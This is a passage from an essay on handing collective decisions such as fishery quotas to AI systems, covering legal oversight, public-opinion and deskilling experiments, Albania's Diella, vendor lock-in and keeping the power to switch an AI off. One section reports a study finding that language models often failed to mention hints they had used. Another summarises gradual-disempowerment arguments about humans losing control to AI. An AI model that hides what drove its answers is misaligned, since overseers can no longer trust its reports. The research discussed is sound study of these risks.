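| What may it decide? | Specific matters; major questions need explicit authority | The yearly catch, but not the closure of a harbour |
| How must it decide? | It publishes a proposal, takes comments and gives its real reasons | It publishes draft quotas and answers the crews' objections |
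| Who checks? | Courts examine the reasons and the evidence | A tribunal examines the reasons and the data |

Caputo suggests that some decisions may be too important to delegate freely. For example, people might have to design the rules for military AI themselves, or closely supervise an AI that designs them. For other decisions, he would let an AI do more. It could research and propose the threshold at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. It could also assign a company's safety testers to different risks, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any large shift.

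Procedural rules matter most when overseers cannot judge the substance of a decision. A court may be unable to tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but it can check whether the agency looked at the evidence and answered serious objections. American lawyers call this "hard look" review. The agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it had at the time, not better ones its lawyers thought of later. Public comments are also useful, because people affected by a rule often know things the agency does not, as Flint's residents did.

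The Supreme Court applies the intelligible principle requirement loosely. It has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as vague as regulating "in the public interest". Officials can interpret a vague instruction using a shared sense of what Congress wanted, and Congress can summon them if they get it wrong. An AI told to "save the fishery" might choose a plan that bankrupts eight crews, so its mandate needs to be much more exact than an agency's.

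Somebody other than the AI also has to interpret that mandate. American courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024, and Caputo takes the ruling to mean that deference had given agencies too much freedom with too little oversight. Whether or not the ruling was right for agencies, it makes sense to deny such deference to an AI whose developers may not be able to predict how it will read an unclear instruction.

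### Where an AI differs from an agency

Caputo accepts that administrative law does not fit many problems of AI governance, but says little about where it fails. One such place is the duty to give real reasons. A court that doubts an official's explanation can order the agency to produce its emails, or question witnesses under oath. A language model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

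Those models are now old, and Caputo is more optimistic. He thinks monitoring a model's reasoning and studying its internal workings could eventually give people a better guarantee than they get from human agencies. AI also has the clear advantage that a tribunal could rerun the quota system with a crew's home port changed and see whether the crew's quota changed too, which nobody can do with an official.

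Penalties are harder to transfer to AI. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and an official who breaks the law may be fired or prosecuted. These penalties don't deter software, so the law has to penalise its supplier and the officials who rely on it. A private supplier may also update its model after the public has commented on the old version. A law could require a fresh review whenever the model changes, but that would delay fixes for known faults.

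Courts also depend on agencies working fairly slowly. An agency may spend a year on a rule, and judges can then spend months reviewing it. In that time, an AI could make a million individual decisions and repeat the same mistake in all of them, much as Robodebt's income-averaging program repeated its error across cases. Reviewing a few cases after someone complains would be far from enough. Overseers would need to test random samples from the start and have the power to stop the whole system when a sample looked wrong.

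### Human involvement and perceived fairness

Many laws respond to these worries by keeping a person involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much involvement the public wants. They had 1,598 people in the United States read about decisions on where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw only one way of making the decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without knowing the outcome.

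| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human who always makes a separate analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually just relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone, with no human able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred to have a human do the work with the algorithm's help, partly because they expected that combination to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why they liked the algorithm least when it decided alone. The differences were modest. About a third of a standard deviation separated the top and bottom rows, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale. The participants were online workers, 63 percent of them men, and were not personally subject to any of the decisions.

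The middle two rows are the most awkward for lawmakers. Participants saw no significant difference in fairness between a human who decided alone and one who mostly followed the machine, even though they had read that the second human seldom checked its output. A government could therefore satisfy the public with fairly little oversight, so perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs.

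### Blame for a machine's mistakes

Officials may also want to delegate to avoid blame. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, looked for this motive in an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

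After a good outcome, delegating made no significant difference. The average payments after a bad outcome were:

| Available delegate | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| An algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

On average, people gave a small reward even after a failure, so "punishment" in the study means a smaller reward. After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received significantly more than people who had failed personally (*p* = 0.041), but people who had delegated to a person did not. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment, but they did not test whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. Their published figures imply a *p*-value of about 0.2 for that comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The participants also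 did not try to exploit any advantage of the machine, as the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56 percent) and to a person (46 percent) did not differ significantly.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can shift blame onto machines especially easily. Flint's managers, its regulator and the governor's office spread responsibility among themselves without any software. With or without software, the sensible precaution is to name the person who will answer for a decision before anyone makes it.

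### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times (2025) reported. Corruption in tenders is partly a collective action problem. Most firms would be better off if everyone bid honestly, but a firm that refuses to pay bribes loses contracts to those that pay.

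Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The opposition went to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the system's decisions, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*.

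Diella's actual powers have been much smaller than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real part in decisions, and the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. Rama himself said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. Tirana Post's *Rama from Berlin* reported that in Berlin he announced 83 smaller assistants for members of parliament and said people should make the final decisions.

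By the end of Diella's first year, prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, and that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the contracts under suspicion did not include Diella's development. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

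Rama continued to expand the project. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Diella was meant to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On 17 November the government used a video of the avatar to present a new centralised procurement system, which JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) describes as an effort to increase transparency and cut bureaucracy. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), Rama announced that everything now goes through Diella. That could mean the software files the bids, checks them for irregularities or picks the winner, and each role would need a different level of oversight.

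Procurement meets some of Tucker's conditions fairly well. Nearly everyone agrees that tenders should be honest, and politicians may be tempted to favour their friends. But a central bank protects against such temptation only because ministers do not control it. A state agency maintains Diella, which is under the authority of the prime minister, whose government awards many of the contracts. An independent auditor with access to every bid would be a better check on the government, whether or not the auditor used AI.

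### Rules on human control

EU law already limits fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Albania, a candidate for EU membership, has promised to align its laws with EU law.

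*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's 30 November call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI.

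The proposal does not specify which humans should have control, or over what. Flint's water was under human control throughout, but the people who drank it did not have that control. If a compact required only a human signature, an official who usually just relies on the algorithm could satisfy it. A stronger compact would have to require that reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to reject a decision, and that the people affected can challenge it.

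Governments will also face a collective action problem in keeping any such agreement. Careful review takes time and money, and a country that relaxes it may hope to gain an advantage over others. As with climate treaties, the easiest agreement to sign would require little more than governments already do. Independent checks are the most useful item on Burnham's list because they would let each country see whether the others were complying.

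## Dependence and the power to take decisions back

A promise that humans will keep control of AI means little if they can no longer do the work without it. Suppose a fishing cooperative has the legal right to stop using its AI quota system at a month's notice, but nobody there has estimated a fish stock for ten years. Without the system, the crews would have no quotas they could trust. Despite its legal right, the cooperative has lost revocability, the practical ability to take the power back.

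Dependence of this kind builds up in four steps, which can come in any order. A community can check each one separately:

| Step | In the fishery | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Skills go unused | Nobody practises estimating the stock | Set a trial quota without the AI |
| Local institutions lapse | The crews' committee stops meeting | See whether members still attend and settle disputes |
| Suppliers and data become hard to replace | Only the supplier can read the catch records | Ask an outside expert to reproduce last year's quotas |
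| Those governed lose bargaining power | The operator needs nothing from the crews | Work out what the operator would lose if they stopped cooperating |

A fishery can pass one check and fail another. For example, its crews may own all their data but have nobody who can use it, or they may have all the skills they need but no committee in which to agree on a quota.

### Skills that go unused

The best-known measurements of lost skill come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed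 more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the centres had also become busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and reports finding no other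 direct evidence of deskilling.

The results of a Norwegian trial are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
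|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But their trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

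These studies bear on politics only by analogy. A doctor repeats the same task hundreds of times a year and a laboratory can check the result, whereas a fishery sets its quotas once a year, needs many people to do it, and has no agreed measure of how well they did. The Norwegian doctors were also returning to work they already knew. After 20 years of AI quotas, most crews would never have negotiated one, so they would have no skill to recover. A fishery can still use the Polish centres' method of keeping some days free of AI, which exposed a decline that the AI's help would otherwise have hidden.

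### Outside rules and local cooperation

Crews may remember how to negotiate but not trust each other enough to do it. Outside rules can make this worse by weakening voluntary cooperation, an effect called crowding out. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) tested for this effect in rural Colombia.

In a game, 14 groups of eight villagers chose how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest. Collecting more earned a player more but damaged everyone's water, a conflict many of them knew from daily life. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month. If all eight were selfish, each would choose six and earn about a quarter as much. In the opening rounds, without rules or discussion, players averaged about 4.4 months, so they were already collecting less than selfish players would.

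Five of the groups then faced a government quota of one month. Each player had a 1-in-16 chance of inspection per round, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the limit. This penalty was too weak to make selfish players obey, but in theory it would lead them to choose five months instead of six and raise earnings. The average choice fell below two months at first, then climbed to 4.1 by the last three rounds, about where it had been before the quota. Earnings ended up at 366 pesos a round, down from 403 just before the quota.

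The other nine groups had no quota but could talk for three minutes between rounds. They cut their average to about 3.5 months and kept it there, and their earnings rose from 370 to 471 pesos.

Cardenas and colleagues measured public spirit by how many fewer months players chose to spend collecting wood than would have earned them the most. Under the quota, this gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7. The threat of a fine had made it less profitable to collect a lot of wood, so players who collected as much as before were giving up less for the group. In four of the five groups, the gap had almost disappeared by the end.

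The evidence comes from only five regulated groups, and the drop in earnings overstates the damage because roughly half of it would have come from fines, which would have averaged about 20 pesos per player per round at the final level of collecting. The quota was also easy to break. With the same fine, an inspection chance of about 43 percent would have made one month a selfish player's best choice if everyone else complied. AI monitoring could make inspections that frequent, but people might then obey only because of the fines. The experiment did not test how they would behave without fines, because the quota stayed in force until the end.

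Later studies have looked at what happens after an outside incentive ends, mostly payments to landowners for conservation. In *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023) followed up a randomised trial in Uganda six years after the last payment. People in villages that had received payments were as likely as those in the other villages to choose environmentally friendly tree seedlings. In experiments with 676 Colombian farmers, Moros, Vélez and colleagues found that those who had been paid conserved no less after payments ended than before they began. Farmers who never received payments gradually conserved less, so the payments seem to have left some short-term benefit.

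Incentives can even strengthen people's own motives, an effect that *Markets and the crowding out of conservation‐relevant behavior* (2020) calls crowding in. *In-kind Conservation Payments Crowd in Environmental Values and Increase Support*, a randomised trial in Bolivia, reports this effect for environmental values. However, *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025), a meta-analysis of field experiments, describes earlier research as mixed.

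Payments reward people for conserving, whereas fines treat them as likely offenders, so the results on payments do not overturn the Colombian result. They are evidence against the assumption that any outside help will ruin cooperation. None of these studies measures whether a local committee survives years without work, and fishers who wanted to take decisions back would need that committee.

### Suppliers that are hard to leave

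A cooperative with a working committee may still be unable to afford to change supplier. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, point out that governments often have to accept outside vendors' terms and standard tools. Once AI has replaced a government's own experts, lost knowledge and money already spent make it harder to renegotiate or leave.

Suppose the fishery pays £50,000 a year for its quota system. A rival would charge the same, but changing systems would cost £300,000 to convert records, survey the stock again and run both systems for a season. Switching would therefore cost £550,000 over five years, so the existing supplier could charge up to £110,000 a year before leaving became cheaper. If the cooperative kept complete records in a standard format and changing systems cost only £50,000, that limit would fall to £60,000.

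Owning the records is not enough if the AI also relies on data that only its supplier collects, such as images from the supplier's satellites. A simple published formula, like the one Koster and colleagues derived from their AI planner, avoids much of this problem because it needs only a few figures that users can collect themselves. Contracts can also trap people even when no software is involved, as the terms of Flint's state loan did.

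### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

People with skills, a committee and their own data may still fail to take power back if whoever holds it no longer needs them. Crews can now pressure a fisheries ministry by staying in port or withholding catch reports. If automated boats landed the fish and sensors counted them, a strike would affect the ministry very little.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human labour, that dependence shrinks. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against it. Losses of human influence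 in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce each other until humanity could not reverse them, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, disputes the conclusion that all humans would lose power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned it, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems kept. If the AI was well aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals people intended, owners and political leaders would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. These leaders are few enough that they could probably coordinate to prevent that loss. The author thinks the more likely danger is extreme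 concentration of power among a few people.

The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since a well-aligned system might be less selfish and more competent than people. It adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. But the author finds one version of the argument more convincing than expected, in which competition rewards people for using slightly misaligned AI and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so.

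Supporters of the disempowerment argument can reply that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations serve human interests less well than they appear to. An AI that faithfully served its operator could therefore still work against most people. This seems a good answer to the claim that alignment would solve the problem, but it is less convincing as an argument that even the people at the top would lose power. Still, whether the system or its owners hold the power hardly matters to the fishing crews, because they cannot take it back from either.

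Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the protests and political conflict that might stop it. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, perhaps before it does it, so anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval.

There is some evidence of such resistance. Toronto abandoned a plan for a data-driven "smart city" district, developed with a subsidiary of Google's parent company, after three years of opposition. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had set students' exam grades. But both cases show only that people can stop a system while an alternative still exists: teachers could still grade their students, and Toronto had not yet built its district. Critics who count on having time to respond may therefore have less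 than they expect.

### Trust, felt control and faith in predictions

Public resistance depends partly on whether people notice that they are losing control. Wuttke and colleagues tested this with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks efficiently. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph about a risk, such as the state becoming unable to manage without AI.

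Describing AI as efficient raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 to 4.50. When the description mentioned dependence, that feeling rose to 5.43, and trust fell below its level with human officials. The share of people above the midpoint for loss of control rose from 45 to 82 percent. Warnings that AI decisions were hard to understand or challenge had similar effects.

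Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains lead governments to use more AI, and the public discovers the drawbacks later. The experiment measured reactions to a paragraph about dependence, not to dependence itself. No version of it described a government that kept trained staff and could switch the AI off, so it cannot show whether real safeguards would make people feel more in control.

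People may not become more critical of AI merely by using it. In a 2023 field experiment, more than 1,500 American online workers completed a paid job and several surveys. An algorithm or a human manager, chosen at random, decided who got a better-paid task, although everyone did the same work. Workers with the algorithmic manager were less satisfied and put in less effort, but several days later they were no more or less willing than those with a human manager to have AI make public policy decisions.

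The comments the workers read did change their views. The job involved rating comments about either AI or fashion, and those who read mostly favourable comments about AI became slightly more supportive of using it in policy. A single job is a much weaker experience than years under an AI planner, but the finding suggests that a community should publish the results of its checks for dependence and not rely on people to notice the problem through daily use.

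Another experiment suggests that believing in an AI's predictions can make people act as if their choices were already settled. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1, and participants could take both boxes or only box B. They read that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only B, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking B alone. Yet 42 to 45 percent took only B in the largest study, compared with 15 percent when a random process had filled the box.

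The AI had not predicted anything. In another study, the AI appeared to predict in every round that participants would take both boxes, yet 31 percent still took only box B in the fifth round. Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational, because someone who believes the AI can foresee their choice may reasonably treat that choice as evidence of what is in the box. The effect is not unique to AI, since predictions by human experts influence people somewhat more than AI predictions do in hypothetical scenarios.

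If an AI predicted that a fishery would collapse without its help, crews who believed it might never try to manage the fishery themselves, so the prediction would go untested. Naito and Shirado suggest that AI predictions could support or undermine cooperation, but they did not study groups.

### Teaching groups to manage without the AI

AI could also make people less dependent by teaching them rules they can apply themselves. A cooperative that learned a formula like the one from the flower experiments could stop using the AI.

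People can use a good tool without learning from it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but were not significantly better once it was removed. A randomised aid programme in Sierra Leone improved local public goods and economic outcomes in the short run but had no lasting effect on collective action or on who took part in decisions. An AI meant to build local capacity should therefore be judged by what the group can do when the AI is no longer available.

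Existing commons experiments cannot provide that test, because they measure cooperation while a planner is in place and stop before anyone removes it. A better experiment would have two stages. For the first 20 rounds, researchers would randomly assign groups of four to manage a field of flowers in one of these ways:

| Type of group | Rounds 1–20 |
|---|---|
| Self-managed | Players talk and run the field themselves |
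| AI | The AI planner divides the flowers |
| AI with practice | The AI divides the flowers, but players take over every fifth round |
| Formula | Players learn the simple formula and apply it themselves |

The researchers would then remove the AI, refill every field and let all the groups talk and manage the flowers for another 20 rounds. If groups that had relied on the AI then did worse than the self-managed groups, the AI would have made them dependent. If they did better, they would have learned something from it. The formula groups would show whether people can keep using a rule that AI discovered, and the groups with practice would show whether regular breaks from the AI prevent a decline.

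Suppose 60 percent of self-managed fields survived the second stage but only 40 percent of the AI groups' fields did. Researchers would need about 100 groups of each type, or 1,600 people, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible online, but an hour of play cannot show what happens to a committee that has not met for ten years. To study longer-term effects, researchers could copy the design of *Evaluation of the Permanence of Land Use Change Induced by Payments* (Pagiola, Honey-Rosés and Freire-González, 2016), which resurveyed Colombian households four years after a conservation programme's last payment and compared them with households outside the programme.

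### Making it possible to switch off

A community that wants to be able to stop using its AI needs a fallback that already works. For the fishery, this could be as simple as last year's quotas reduced by a fifth. The fallback has to be ready before the damage becomes serious. If overfishing could ruin the stock in two seasons and training a survey team takes three years, a legal right to switch off the AI offers little protection.

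The fallback also needs people who can run it, which reduces the savings from automation. Suppose an AI could replace five staff who each cost £40,000 a year. Dismissing them all would save £200,000 a year, before the cost of the AI, while keeping two would save £120,000. The £80,000 difference works like an insurance premium, and a council under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to stop paying it. Including the two salaries in the original contract would show the full cost of using the AI from the start.

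Those staff will need the AI's goal, its rules and the data behind its decisions. With these, they can reproduce past quotas, hire another supplier or carry on with a simpler version. Publishing the goal also helps crews who want to keep the software but change its goal.

If the AI's mandate expires after three years, decisions return to the community unless the AI's supporters make the case for renewing it. Crews might still renew it out of habit, so they should first see how well the fishery did in a recent season without the AI.

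Such seasons would also keep people in practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. A fishery could set its own quotas one season in five. If people did 5 percent worse than the AI in that season, the average loss over the five seasons would be only 1 percent. If they did much worse than that, the crews would learn that the fallback was failing in a planned trial instead of an emergency.

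An easy off switch has a drawback when people delegate to help themselves keep a promise. If crews could dismiss the AI whenever it cut their quotas, they would have the same collective action problem as before. One solution is to separate stopping the system from replacing its rules. A majority of crews could stop the AI immediately, but the fishery would then use stricter fallback quotas until crews had approved a new arrangement in two further votes, held six months apart. Crews could then stop a system that was harming them, but stopping it would not let them catch more fish.

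The crews themselves must also be able to call that vote. If only the ministry can switch the system off, the people who live under it cannot revoke the delegation.
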